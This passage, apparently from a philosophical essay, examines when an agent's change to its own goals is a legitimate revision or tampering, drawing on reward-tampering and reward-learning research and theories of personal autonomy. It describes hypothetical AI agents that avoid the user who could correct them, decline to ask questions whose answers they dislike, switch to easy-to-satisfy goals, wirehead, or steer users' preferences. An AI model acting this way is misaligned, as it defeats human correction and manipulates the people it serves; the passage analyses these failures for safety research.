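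Dennis (2020), a computer scientist, also rejects the finality argument, but for different reasons, in *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, a reply to Totschnig. The argument assumes that the agent can predict perfectly which actions will change its goal. No agent can, because a perfect model of reality would have to be as complex as reality. An agent might therefore change its utility function by accident. Many practical systems also don't strictly maximise expected utility. They may settle for a good option they can find quickly, or prefer a safe option to a risky one with a higher expected value. Dennis thinks such systems could sometimes change their utility functions deliberately.

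Dennis also doubts that an agent needs to be able to change its final goal to be fully autonomous. An AI whose highest aim is to serve humanity might have a temporary aim of making paper clips, then choose something else to make once there were enough. Totschnig would probably object that the highest aim never changes. Dennis replies that an agent that took up and dropped aims so flexibly would look fully autonomous to many people.

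Dennis's two-level agent is a convenient case for judging a revision because its designers have written down both the criterion and the purpose behind it. An inspector can score a change in the lower aim by the higher one, but the higher aim, "serving humanity", is much harder to measure than paper clips. Dennis's accidental changes are simpler to classify. An agent that altered its function without foreseeing the change hasn't made a reasoned revision, even if the new function happens to be better.

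### Small steps and the choice of baseline

An agent that revises itself repeatedly has many earlier criteria, and a new change may be acceptable by some of them and not by others. Scott Alexander's *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012) illustrates this with a story about Gandhi. Someone offers him a million dollars to take a pill that will make him 1% less reluctant to murder. He accepts, because he will still be very peaceful and can give the money to charity. The original Gandhi might be willing to take five pills and no more. But after five pills he is 5% less reluctant to murder, and he doesn't mind losing another 5%. If each version of Gandhi tolerates a further drop of that size, he will end up murdering people. The original Gandhi would have refused a single pill that had this effect.

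The walker could do something similar by cutting her step target by 5% every month. Each new target is close to the last, and if her idea of being fit slips at the same pace, no cut will seem large to her. After one year the target is about 4,300 steps, and after three it is under 1,300.

Self-modifying AI agents could drift in a comparable way, even if they score every change by their original function. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) drop the assumption that the agent optimises perfectly. Their agent may choose a plan whose total value is up to ε below the best available. Because it discounts the future by a factor of γ per step, a loss of δ at step *t* lowers the plan's initial value by only γ^(*t*−1) × δ. The agent can therefore accept a loss at step *t* as large as ε/γ^(*t*−1), up to the maximum of 1/(1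 − γ).

If γ is 0.9 and ε is 0.1, the possible loss is about 0.3 at step 11 and reaches the maximum of 10 by step 45. This is a worst case, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every such agent will do so badly. They also show that the loss doesn't grow over time if the agent optimises perfectly but has small errors in its utility function, beliefs or discount factor. Their result gives an inspector good reason to score a change at several later dates rather than rely only on a discounted total, which can make a distant disaster look negligible.

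Comparing every change with the agent's first criterion would guard against drift and stop Gandhi and the walker, but it would also bind people to whatever they happened to want at the beginning. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies the same choice for AI systems that can change what their users want. In one example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a user called Bob. He hates the first exposure, which scores −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later exposure scores +100. If the system scores each step by what Bob wants at the time, three exposures total +100, so the system does better by converting him.

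Scoring every step by Bob's initial preferences prevents this if he starts out uninterested in conspiracies, but if he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the system will work to keep him one. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". They also describe a therapy chatbot trained on the initial preferences of a user who approves of his own unhealthy thought patterns. The chatbot is likely to encourage those patterns, even if he would have come to question them.

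An agent's later self may be either more corrupted or wiser than its earlier one. In a case that Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but if he became one he would dislike the life. Becoming a poet would therefore satisfy his earlier ends but not his later ones. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing or combining baselines. Each either permits influence that people could reasonably object to or is so cautious that doing nothing is often the best action. They also note that a different story can make the influence on Bob, in another of their examples, seem desirable without changing any of the numbers, so the mathematical structure alone may not determine the right baseline.

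Another option is to combine the baselines. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) cites a proposal by the philosopher Richard Pettigrew that a rational choice should give some weight to the values of one's past, present and future selves. A simple version for the chess player would average each option's value under the player's current function and under the function it would have later. With equal weights, leaving the function alone scores 9, correcting the error scores 7.5 and "return 1" scores 5.5. This rejects the tampering, but no weights would make the correction win, because both functions give it less than 9. If the later function gets more than eight-ninths of the weight, "return 1" scores highest. Averaging is a reasonable way to be fair to several selves with genuine concerns, but an agent that can design its future self can also choose the values that self contributes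 to the average.

Alexander's remedy is a fence, a limit that Gandhi sets while he still has his original values. He could give his most valuable possessions to a friend, who will destroy them if he takes more than five pills. This stops the gradual change in his values, but a rigid fence would also stop an honest change of mind. For most purposes it seems better to treat the fence as a point where somebody must review the whole series of changes. The walker might agree with a friend that if her target falls below 6,000, they will compare it with the original 8,000 rather than last month's figure.

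Such a review needs to establish what happened between the first criterion and the latest one. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), which considers how AI systems should respond when people's moral preferences shift, argues that one has to understand the mechanism of a change to know whether to respect it. Gandhi's pills gave him no new information about violence and only made him mind it less, so his original self would have no reason to accept the result. A pacifist who came to support a particular war after years of working with its refugees might also end up with a view far from their original one. But they could describe what they had seen to their earlier self, who might be persuaded.

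## Telling learning what to value from controlling what one learns

A pacifist who comes to support a war after years of working with its refugees may have learned something about violence. But suppose the pacifist was already tempted to support the war and took the job because it seemed likely to change their mind. They would hear the same stories and could later give the same reasons, but they would have chosen the experience for the view it was likely to produce.

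Designers of AI systems face a similar problem when an agent learns its reward function from people while already acting on what it has learned. The agent may score better by getting those people to set an easy task than by finding out which task they want done.

### Visiting the user or flipping the parameters

In their 2021 paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues compare several designs in a version of their rocks-and-diamonds grid. Here the agent can let the user correct its reward function, or it can change the function itself. At each step it receives

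reward = *θ*₁ × (diamonds in the goal area) + *θ*₂ × (rocks in the goal area),

where each parameter is +1 or −1. The user wants diamonds, but the parameters start the wrong way round, with diamonds at −1 and rocks at +1. If the agent visits the user's square, the user sets both to their intended values. Each parameter also has a square of its own, and its sign flips when the agent stands there.

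To compare the designs, suppose the agent can reach one diamond and two rocks. The last column gives the intended reward per step after the agent finishes collecting.

| Design | What the agent does | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard learner | Sets both parameters to +1 and collects everything | −1 |
| Protects its current function | Avoids the user and the parameter squares, and gathers rocks | −2 |
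| Ignores future changes to its function | Neither avoids the user nor touches the parameters, and gathers diamonds | 1 |
| Direct learner | Goes to the user first, then gathers diamonds | 1 |
| Counterfactual learner | Works out what the user would have taught it, and gathers diamonds | 1 |

The standard learner plans for whatever reward it will actually receive. With both parameters at +1, it observes a reward of 3 from the three objects, the most it can get.

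The next two designs use current-function optimisation, in which the agent scores its plans by the reward function it has when it makes them. One plans like the realistic agent and so protects its current function. In this grid that function rewards rocks, so the agent avoids the one person who could correct it.

The other agent ignores future changes, much like the ignorant agent, so it has no reason to seek or avoid a correction. It passes the user on its way, is corrected, and gathers diamonds from then on. If the user had stood in a far corner, it would presumably have kept gathering rocks. Designers may want an agent that accepts correction this readily, but it isn't trying to find out what is worth gathering.

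The direct learner treats the intended reward function as a fixed but unknown fact, and whatever the user does as evidence about it. It can't change the fact, so its only reason to influence the evidence is to make it more informative. It visits the user as soon as possible if it knows that the user's corrections are reliable, and it would disregard a source it knew to be unreliable.

The counterfactual learner optimises the function it would have ended up with if it had followed some fixed, harmless course of action, such as going to the user and staying there. It can predict that function once it knows how the user makes corrections. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the idea with an envelope. If we tell an agent to maximise whatever reward someone writes in the envelope during the next hour, it can write the reward itself.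 If we tell it to maximise what someone would have written had we never switched it on, it can still write a message, but that message is no evidence of what it has to maximise.

### Raising a score by choosing whom to ask

A learner has no reason to learn unless it cares about the goals it will later have. *Value learners & wireheading* gives the example of a drone that must bring you a sandwich but doesn't know whether you are at home or at work. It can find out for a small penalty. Its current goals are split evenly between the two places, so by those goals the penalty brings no benefit. The drone has a reason to find out only if it scores its later actions by the goal it will have by then. But an agent that does this can also gain by arranging to end up with an easy goal.

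Armstrong and colleagues give the example of a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. Success is easier for a banker, so the child scores 10 if the answer is "banker" and 1 if it is "doctor". Suppose, with invented probabilities, that the mother would say "banker" with probability 0.8 and the father with probability 0.3. The child expects 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 1 = 8.2 from asking the mother and 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 1 = 3.7 from asking the father. The child can more than double the expected score by choosing whom to ask.

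The advantage disappears if the child treats the answer as evidence. Suppose one career really does suit the child better, and before the child asks, each is equally likely to be the better fit. The mother is keen on banking and often recommends it to people it doesn't suit, while the father is wary of it.

| | Mother | Father |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of "banker" if banking suits the child | 95% | 55% |
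| Chance of "banker" if medicine suits the child | 65% | 5% |
| Overall chance of "banker" | 80% | 30% |
| Chance that banking suits the child, after "banker" | 59% | 92% |
| Chance that banking suits the child, after "doctor" | 12.5% | 32% |
| Average of the last two, weighted by how likely each answer is | 50% | 50% |

Whichever parent the child asks, the expected probability that banking is right stays at 50%, and the expected score stays at 5.5. The mother's answer of "banker" is weak evidence because she would probably have given it anyway. If the child then chooses the career that looks more likely to suit, that choice is right 65% of the time after asking the mother and 75% after asking the father. A child who wants to learn which career is right therefore has a reason to ask the father, while one who wants an easy goal will ask the mother.

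Armstrong and colleagues define two properties that separate these cases. A learning process is unriggable if the agent's actions can't change, on average, which reward function it will end up with. It is uninfluenceable if facts about the environment determine the reward function and the agent's actions only reveal them. In symbols, let *R* be a reward function, *h* the agent's history of actions and observations, and *μ* a possible environment. The process is uninfluenceable if

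P(*R* | *h*) = Σ P(*R* | *μ*) × P(*μ* | *h*), summed over every *μ*.

The agent's history affects which environment it thinks it is in, but not which reward function goes with each environment.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable process can still be influenceable. Suppose the child again treats the answer as final, and each parent is equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor", independently of the other. The chance of "banker" is then 50% whichever parent the child asks, so the process is unriggable. But the parents disagree in half of the possible worlds, and in those worlds the child's choice of parent determines the career. If the parents were certain to agree, asking either one would only reveal what both thought, and the process would be uninfluenceable.

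This gap can matter a great deal. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides which side an agent will play in a game of chess, and the agent earns a reward if its side wins. Before the toss, it can choose to earn the reward if its opponent wins instead. Whether or not it switches, there is a one-half chance that the reward will be for a white win, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will switch, because losing at chess on purpose is much easier than winning.

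Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, had already found that a condition on averages is too weak. He first required that an agent's expected future confidence in any set of values equal its present confidence, which he called "conservation of expected ethics". He then required this to hold given any fact the agent might learn. The chess player fails the stricter condition because, given that the coin lands heads, its choice completely determines which side it wants to win. In a comment on Armstrong's *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (2020), Ryan Carey tentatively described the difference in the language of medical trials. A process is unriggable if the agent's decision has no effect on the reward function on average, and uninfluenceable if it has no effect in any individual case.

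### Signs that an agent steered the lesson

An agent can control what it learns by choosing not to ask. Armstrong's 2015 paper describes an agent that gives equal weight to baking cakes and killing people. It can either bake one cake or cause three deaths. It has worked out that if it asks which is right, the answer will be "cake", which would give it a score of 1. If it doesn't ask, killing keeps its weight of one half, and causing three deaths has an expected score of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. The agent therefore chooses not to ask, because that gives it the higher expected score.

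Armstrong and colleagues reproduced this behaviour by training agents in a small grid based on the career example. Money was worth 10 to a banker, a stethoscope was worth 1 to a doctor, and each move cost 0.1. When both parents would have said "doctor", the agent avoided them and went straight for the money. It scored 4.9 by its own measure, but −0.1 by the reward function its parents would have given it. When the mother was certain to say "banker", the agent went to hear her say it before collecting the money, and scored 9.5. A counterfactual learner went straight to the money and scored 9.9.

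An agent may even accept a loss by every standard it is considering. Suppose a child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", and that asking the mother loses a point whichever career the child ends up with. The child still asks her, because doing so gives a score of 9 instead of 1. Armstrong and colleagues prove that any riggable process could produce sacrifices like this if someone relabelled the reward functions suitably. Such a sacrifice is a telling sign for an inspector, because an agent that only wanted information would have no reason to accept a larger loss to consult the less informative source.

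The mark of legitimate revision, then, is that the agent cannot choose the verdict by choosing its actions. It can choose what to investigate, whom to ask and when to stop. But if it knows in advance which way a source leans, it has to allow for that bias, as the child does by giving little weight to the mother's "banker". The walker who reads only articles against step counting can still learn from them, as long as she remembers that she went looking for criticism and would have found some in any case.

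This standard is very demanding when applied to whole learning processes. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a process which people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, and nearly all human learning is like that. Someone judging a single change can ask more narrowly whether the agent used the chance to rig the process. It may have avoided a question whose answer it could guess, or stopped asking as soon as it got a welcome answer. *Value learners & wireheading* also suggests asking whether an artificial agent would gain by pressing a magic button that rewrote its teachers' brains. If it would, the design has a problem even if no such button exists.

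### What an honest learner can still get wrong

An agent can avoid steering what it learns and still do harm in how it gets information. Everitt and colleagues point out that a direct learner might forcefully interrogate the user to learn their preferences sooner. It would not steer the answer, since it wants the true one, but the user would not welcome the interrogation.

The mark also doesn't cover what the agent does once it has a standard. A reader of *Learning and manipulating learning*, an informal account of the work on rigging, imagines an agent whose reward function measures how much its teacher smiles. The agent's actions can't change this function, so the learning process is unriggable, but the agent still has a strong incentive to inject the teacher with a drug that causes smiling. To catch this, an inspector would have to check whether the criterion still tracks what it was meant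 to track.

Another drawback is that the direct learner relies on an assumed link between evidence and value. It never observes the intended reward, so it can't learn from experience how the user's behaviour relates to that reward. The designer has to specify the relationship. One common assumption is that users act more or less rationally in pursuit of what they want, but this doesn't describe a user whom the agent has drugged or deceived. If the designer gets the link wrong, the agent may also dismiss a valid correction as uninformative.

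The counterfactual learner can learn the link from experience, provided that the user would behave the same in the imagined world as in the real one. But it may ignore a correction that the user would not have made in the imagined world. Suppose the user realises that the diamonds are fakes only by watching the agent work. The agent has no reason to heed the correction, because the user would not have noticed the fakes if the agent had stayed put. Everitt and colleagues suggest making learners indifferent to changes in their learning process, just as some of the other agents they describe are indifferent to changes in their reward function, so that users can replace a bad process.

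*Learning and manipulating learning* gives an example in which an honest way of learning is less accurate than one that can be manipulated. An AI must find out whether people prefer cake or death, and it can ask two guards, one of whom always lies. If it asks one at random and believes the answer, this counts as proper learning because the answer depends on facts outside its control, but half the time it will adopt the wrong goal. Identifying the truthful guard before asking would be more accurate. But an AI that follows this rule can be riggable, since it could foresee an unwelcome answer and stop investigating before it was quite sure which guard to trust.

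### When there may be nothing to learn

In the examples so far, there was always a fact to learn. The user in the grid wants diamonds, and step counts are either a good or a bad measure of fitness. It is less clear what the walker could learn that would settle whether to care about fitness or chess. An autotelic agent may have no user whose intentions it could look up, and if nothing makes one of its ends right or wrong, it is hard to see what would count as evidence about that end.

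*We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* distinguishes learning from learning about. A system can learn by adapting its behaviour without representing anything, but to learn about something it needs beliefs that could be mistaken. If there is no fact about what an agent should value, changes to its criteria are only adaptations, and honest teaching is just another influence on them.

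Moral realists hold that some aims are better than others whatever anyone thinks. On this view, an agent can be wrong about its ends, and its actions can't change which ends are right. An uninfluenceable process needs this sort of fact, but the agent would still need to know what counts as evidence about it. *Learning and manipulating learning* argues that observable facts never establish preferences without some further assumption, and that moral realists differ from its author mainly in finding the assumptions obvious. Carroll and colleagues similarly point out that choosing a single "correct" reward function for an AI system requires a moral stance. Objective value may well exist, but two inspectors with different moral views could disagree about whether the same agent had learned anything, so they can't rely on it to settle a disputed case.

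Another answer is that the missing fact is what the agent itself would want if it were better informed. People talk as if they could be wrong about this, for instance when they say they thought they wanted something until they tried it. *We Don't Know Our Own Values* proposes that feelings of reward are evidence about our values, and gives the example of eating escamoles, a Mexican dish, for the first time. They taste good, so you decide you like them. Then you learn that they are ant larvae, and feel disgusted. But you realise that you would feel disgust at any insect in your mouth, whatever you valued, so you give the feeling less weight.

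By the same reasoning, any pleasure the walker takes in meeting a target of zero is not evidence about her values, because her own edit fully explains it. An unexpected pleasure in a long game of chess is better evidence, since she did nothing to produce it except play.

The agent's other values can also provide evidence. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) argues that we can infer what people value from their other values as well as from their behaviour, because many values serve more basic ones. If the walker has always enjoyed close contests and lost interest in running when her rivals moved away, chess fits something she already cared about.

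This seems the most useful answer for people, but what someone would want if better informed may depend on which facts they learn and in what order. Like satisfaction, it is no guide for an agent that can rewire its own responses or never had any.

The remaining answer constrains only how the agent revises its values and doesn't assume any fact about the right ends. In *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, London and Mohseni (2025) model an agent that refines its values by thinking about its options in more detail. Their main constraint is that the agent's current valuation of an option must equal the valuation it expects to have after reflection. They prove that refinement then has positive expected value if it is free and might reveal a difference between versions of the agent's best option.

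For example, suppose the walker rates an evening at the chess club at 5 out of 10, and this is her best option. She suspects that if she thought about it, she would rate serious games at 8 and friendly ones at 2, or the other way round, but she can't tell which. If she just turned up, she would be equally likely to get either kind, so the average is still 5. Once she has thought about it, she can choose the kind she rates at 8. She gains 3 points by choosing better, without raising her opinion of chess evenings in general. Somebody about to enter the desire machine breaks the rule, because they rate their damp flat at 2 now and expect to rate it at 10 afterwards.

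London and Mohseni intend their model for people working out commitments they already endorse, and they set aside experiences that transform what a person wants. The model therefore covers the walker's choice between kinds of chess better than her choice between chess and fitness. Their constraint is also a condition on averages, so it may leave the kind of loophole the chess player with the coin could exploit.

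Carroll and colleagues propose a stricter procedure for AI systems that influence people. The system may act only if every set of preferences the person could come to have would rate the result at least as highly as the result of doing nothing, so nobody has to decide which preferences are right. But in the case of Bob, the potential conspiracy theorist, this rule only allows the system to leave him alone. If applied to an agent's own revisions, it would block most changes between rival aims.

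A procedural test can show that an agent steered itself towards a verdict, but passing the test doesn't show that the agent discovered anything. Where there is a definite question, such as whether steps track fitness, the inspector can also check whether the evidence supports the answer. With final ends, that second check may not be possible. If the walker decides to play chess and doesn't claim that anything proved it better, she hasn't rigged an inquiry, because she didn't conduct one. If she says that the evidence convinced her, it is fair to ask what evidence would have persuaded her to go back to walking in the hills.

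## Deciding whether the change was the agent's own

Suppose the walker wants to play chess only because a friend who runs the local club hypnotised her. Chess is a real test, she isn't protecting a flattering score, and she didn't steer any inquiry. She did nothing, so she hasn't tampered with anything. But it would be odd to call the change her own reasoned revision, because her friend caused it.

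Philosophers discuss such cases in theories of personal autonomy, or self-government. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) describes brainwashing and addiction as their favourite examples of threats to autonomy, but reports no agreement about what exactly the threat is. In some theories, autonomy depends only on the agent's present attitudes, while in others it also depends on how the agent acquired them.

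### Wants about wants

The best-known theory of the first kind is in Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). Frankfurt distinguishes first-order desires, which are desires to do something, such as take a drug, from second-order desires, which are desires to have, or not to have, a first-order desire. For example, a doctor who treats addicts might want to feel the craving to understand it, without wanting to take the drug. Frankfurt is mainly interested in a stronger attitude, the second-order volition, which is wanting a particular desire to be the one that moves you to act.

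Frankfurt compares three addicts with the same irresistible craving. The unwilling addict hates the craving and always fights it, but always loses. He wants to act on his desire to abstain, so he can truthfully say that the force moving him isn't his own. The wanton addict may be clever about getting the drug, but doesn't care which of his desires he acts on. The willing addict is delighted with his condition, and would try to restore the craving if it faded. His will isn't free, since he would take the drug whatever he wanted to want. But because he wants the craving to move him, Frankfurt holds that he has made this will his own and may be morally responsible for taking the drug.

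A wirehead that approves of its new criterion is in the same position as the willing addict. Suppose the warehouse robot also ranks its own aims, and ranks "keep one pallet where it is" first after its edit. The robot acts on this aim, wants to act on it, and would restore it if a fault weakened it, so the aim is the robot's own by Frankfurt's test.

The test is this easy to pass because it sets few conditions on the approval. Frankfurt allows that people can form second-order volitions capriciously, without serious thought. It also doesn't matter if someone else deliberately caused the willing addict's addiction. Frankfurt says the addict and that person may then both be fully responsible for his taking the drug, much as two people who flick separate switches at the same moment may each be fully responsible for turning on a light.

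An inspector could ask whether the agent also approves of its approval. Frankfurt sees no theoretical limit to such questions, but thinks that a person who commits decisively to a desire has answered them all. This view is sensible for ordinary people, who would otherwise never make up their minds. It is less helpful with the robot, which could edit its approval at every level an inspector checked.

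### Why approval afterwards is weak evidence

With one more line, the edit that gives the robot its pallet aim could also make it rank that aim first. The robot's approval, which is supposed to show that the change was its own, would then be a product of that change. Hyun's *Individual Autonomy and Authenticity* (1999) makes the same objection to theories like Frankfurt's, arguing that higher-order desires may themselves come from indoctrination, so appealing to them doesn't guarantee that a desire is the agent's own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that a manipulator could even make the victim's approval highly responsive to reasons.

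An agent's approval of a change is weaker evidence that the change was legitimate if tampering can also produce that approval. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that half of the changes an inspector sees are legitimate and that agents later approve of 90% of those. Suppose also that they approve of 30% of the changes made by tampering when the tampering doesn't affect their judgment. An approved change then has a 75% chance of being legitimate. If tampering always makes the agent approve, the chance falls to 47%, slightly below the 50% chance before the inspector asked.

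The agent's later approval is therefore useful evidence only if the change left it able to disapprove. The smoker who takes a drug to stop the craving can still judge whether taking it was a good idea, assuming the drug affects the craving and not the smoker's opinions about smoking. An inspector can compare the robot's code before and after the edit to see whether the part that ranks aims has changed. This is much harder with a neural network, because the same weights may produce both the aim and the approval.

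### How the agent came by its values

Alfred Mele, a philosopher of action, gives a standard example of why history might matter. Ann is a philosopher devoted to her work, and her colleague Beth cares more about other things. Overnight, brainwashers replace Beth's values with copies of Ann's. In the morning Beth is as devoted to philosophy as Ann and just as pleased about it. Most people would say only Ann's values are her own, though the two women now have the same attitudes.

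In *Beyond History*, Weimer (2009) argues that we can distinguish such twins only by their pasts. Beth need not have lost an ability that her twin has, such as the ability to criticise her values. The brainwashers could have left that ability intact but made her new values so central to her that she uses them to judge everything else and seldom thinks to judge them.

Frankfurt accepts that the twins are alike. In *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation and Blame*, Talbert (2009) reports Frankfurt's insistence that an agent with the right attitudes to her desires is responsible for acting on them, however invasively someone manipulated her. Talbert mostly agrees, and defends this conclusion for another of Mele's examples, in which manipulators turn a woman into a psychological duplicate of the murderer Charles Manson. If she then maliciously injures somebody, Talbert argues, her ill will is real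 and blaming her is reasonable. That may well be right about blame, but we can hold an agent responsible for acting on a criterion without crediting the agent with revising it.

Gerald Dworkin kept the idea of approval but restricted how it could arise. In *The Concept of Autonomy* (1981), he says that autonomous people identify with the influences that motivate them, and that the process of identification must meet procedural constraints, a requirement he calls procedural independence. As quoted in Vice's *Personal Autonomy* (1999), he excludes influences that make the process "in some way alien to the individual". Beth doesn't meet this requirement because the brainwashers produced her approval.

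It is hard to say which influences are alien, since parents and teachers also shape what people approve of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that it is very hard to separate reasoning that supports autonomy from reasoning that undermines it without already assuming an account of autonomy. Vice also argues that people can meet both of Dworkin's conditions and still not be autonomous. One of her examples is Stevens, the butler in Kazuo Ishiguro's *The Remains of the Day*, whose social position has shaped his character so that he cannot govern his own life. She proposes considering the content of a person's values as well. This might resolve the Stevens case, but it would require an inspector to decide which aims a self-governing agent may have, and a legitimate revision can end in an aim that looks dull or servile to others.

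John Christman's account asks whether the person would have gone along with the process. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, sets out its original conditions:

- The person did not resist the development of the desire, or would not have resisted it if they had paid attention to it.
- Nothing that inhibits self-reflection explains the lack of resistance.
- The person's reflection is at least minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

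Beth presumably fails the first condition, because she would have fought off the brainwashers if she had noticed them.

Christman later revised the test so that a motive is the person's own only if they would not feel alienated from it after sustained reflection on how it arose. This works well for someone who drops their dislike of a colleague after learning that it came only from a rumour spread by a rival. It might also work for the fox who calls the grapes sour. But Weimer points out that a person's present attitudes determine how they would respond to such reflection. If Beth learned about the brainwashers, she might be grateful to them for making philosophy a larger part of her life.

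Mele's own theory, as Weimer sets it out, disqualifies a value if it arose in a way that bypassed the agent's capacities for control over its mental life, such as the ability to assess and revise its principles, and the agent is practically unable to get rid of it as a result. *Once More, Without Feeling* (Mogensen, 2025) uses a similar condition, under which a robot would be autonomous if it had abilities such as rational reflection and no value of this kind determined its behaviour.

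An inspector applying a historical test can ask whether a later change to an artificial agent's criteria bypassed the agent's control, but the question has little meaning for the agent's first criterion. A designer usually installs that criterion before the agent has any control to bypass, and much the same is true of infants and their first wants.

### When the agent manipulates itself

In brainwashing, one person manipulates another, but in reward tampering the manipulator and the victim may be the same agent. For example, the walker might hire a hypnotist to make her content with a target of zero steps, only because she is tired of missing her target of 8,000.

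Dworkin's condition gives no clear answer about the walker. If an alien influence means one that comes from somebody else's plans, she passes, because the plan was hers. If it means one that bypasses a person's own reflection, she fails, because the hypnotist produced her contentment directly. The second reading seems better for judging self-revision, because it rules out the walker's change but not the smoker's. The smoker's drug removes a craving without determining what the smoker thinks of cigarettes.

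The walker meets Christman's original condition that she not resist the change, since she paid for it. She could still fail the test by hiding her motive from herself. But an agent that knows what it is doing may pass, like the robot that logs that it is adopting the pallet aim to maximise its score. The later version of the test doesn't help much either, because the walker already knows how her contentment arose and, after the hypnosis, doesn't mind.

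Mele's theory explicitly exempts bypassing that the agent arranged or carried out itself, as Weimer notes. This is reasonable if the aim is to tell whether someone else has taken over a person's mind, but it also exempts every agent that wireheads itself. A historical test can therefore show that an agent was the victim of a change, but not whether an agent that made the change itself was tampering.

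### Three people who come to love jazz

AI safety researcher Nora Ammann has proposed judging whether a value change is legitimate by the process that produced it, not by whether the new values are good. Ammann illustrates this with three imaginary people who all end up loving jazz.

Daniel falls asleep from boredom at a concert with a friend, but suspects that he is missing something valuable. He spends several weeks listening attentively and going to more concerts, and slowly comes to love the music. Elsa joins a cult that worships jazz. The cult uses psychological pressure and mind-altering drugs to make its members love jazz too. Finley has no opinion about jazz until a recommender system supplies a stream of videos about it. A few weeks later, Finley is obsessed, reads books on jazz and goes to concerts.

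Ammann suggests two marks of a legitimate change: the person determines the process, and can slow, stop or redirect it along the way. Daniel's change has both, since he chose to listen and could have given up at any time. Elsa may have freely chosen her first meetings with the cult, but its methods undermined her ability to steer what followed.

Finley's case is less clear. Finley didn't set out to appreciate jazz, the system probably served the company's commercial interests, and such platforms can encourage compulsive use. But nobody coerced Finley, who could presumably have closed the app. Ammann concludes that the change has some features of both legitimate and illegitimate change, and allows that legitimacy may come in degrees. It would help to know whether Finley ever tried to stop watching, and what happened.

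Daniel couldn't have fully justified his new taste beforehand, because he didn't have it yet. Ammann borrows an answer from the philosopher Agnes Callard, who argues that people can act on a partial, anticipatory grasp of something's value. The walker could likewise take up chess on a hunch that there was more to it than she could see by watching from a park bench.

The two marks don't cover another difference between Daniel's weeks of listening and the cult's methods. If jazz had had nothing to offer him, he would probably have stayed bored, whereas the cult's drugs would presumably have worked just as well for another kind of music. Someone who took the same drugs at home, choosing each dose and free to stop after any of them, would determine the process and could correct its course. The change would then have both marks, even though the resulting love of jazz would depend very little on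 the music.

One reader objected that a change can be acceptable even if the person can't stop it halfway. They compared it to crossing a hanging bridge where stopping in the middle would be dangerous. If you want to cross, and a wiser, better-informed version of you would agree, being unable to turn back seems a poor reason to forbid the crossing.

Ammann thought this was a strong point, but doubted that there is always a single better-informed self to consult, or that we could know what it would accept. Ammann also admitted that insisting on legitimacy rules out some good changes, normally including pressing a button that made everyone in the world peaceful. Ammann accepted this loss because giving up legitimacy could risk much worse outcomes.

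The objection seems right about temporary commitments. People who check into a locked clinic for a month knowingly bind their later selves, and few would say their recovery isn't their own. But they can reconsider the decision when they come out. If the treatment made them permanently unable to ask whether it had been a good idea, their earlier consent would be much less reassuring.

### Whether the agent can still reconsider

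Mele gives the example of Alice, an addiction specialist who wants to know at first hand what addiction is like. After careful thought, she deliberately gives herself an irresistible desire for heroin. Later she realises that the experiment is more dangerous than she thought and judges it best to get rid of the desire at once, but she can't. Mele concludes that someone can control how a desire develops without having that desire autonomously.

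Weimer thinks a change can be the agent's own even when the agent can't reverse it. When Martin Luther reportedly said that he could do no other, he may have been unable to abandon his reforming values, but that hardly shows they weren't his. A devoted father may be just as unable to stop caring about his children.

Being able to reverse a change isn't enough either. Weimer imagines another researcher who addicts herself. She has exceptional willpower and access to good rehabilitation, so she could quit if she decided to. But the addiction occupies her so completely that she never considers quitting, and if she tried to think about it, she would wrongly conclude that everything was under control.

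Weimer therefore proposes a condition with two parts. The agent must be disposed and able to review a motive rationally when disturbing or unexpected evidence gives it reason to, and it must be able to drop the motive if it concludes that it should. Alice fails the second part because she can review her desire but can't drop it. The other researcher could drop hers, but she fails the first part because she never reviews it. Luther can meet the condition as long as he would respond properly to, say, proof that the biblical passages he relied on were forgeries. The condition doesn't require anyone to re-examine their values constantly, and Luther wouldn't have to start again because of arguments he had already considered.

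This condition explains what is wrong with the chess player that switches its utility function to "return 1". The player may still be able to change the function back, but the new function gives every possible history the same score, including one in which the player loses every game. No result could therefore give it a reason to reconsider the switch. If the player instead corrects the faulty function, winning and losing still affect its score, though it would also need some concern for what the function was meant to reward to notice another error.

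The condition also separates two versions of the walker who cuts her target to zero. If she still wants to be fit, a bad report from her doctor can make her reconsider. If being fit now just means meeting the target, she will probably ignore the report because it has no bearing on her success. Keeping the capacity to reconsider doesn't make a change legitimate, since the first walker may still have acted for a poor reason. But she can find and correct the mistake herself, while the second walker will need someone else to do it.

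Weimer doesn't say exactly what counts as evidence that a motive needs review. The philosopher Richard Arneson would let agents decide in advance how much evidence should make them think again, as long as they stay willing to reconsider that decision too. Weimer objects by imagining a version of Alice who will reconsider only if her husband asks her to. If she learns that heroin is more dangerous than she thought, she has reason to reconsider even if he doesn't ask.

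That is a fair objection to treating the agent's own rule as final, but an inspector can still use a rule made beforehand. The walker might write down, before changing her target, that she will reconsider if she gets out of breath on the stairs. If she later gets out of breath and does not reconsider, she either has a good explanation or has lost some of her ability to reconsider. With software, an inspector could give the same bad news to copies of the agent from before and after the change and see whether both respond.

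### Approval before and after

Since approval afterwards is weak evidence, one could require the agent to approve both before and after the change. An edit can make the agent approve afterwards, but it can't change what the agent thought beforehand. Beth's change fails this test because she would presumably have refused Ann's values. So does the change in the walker whose friend hypnotised her without asking.

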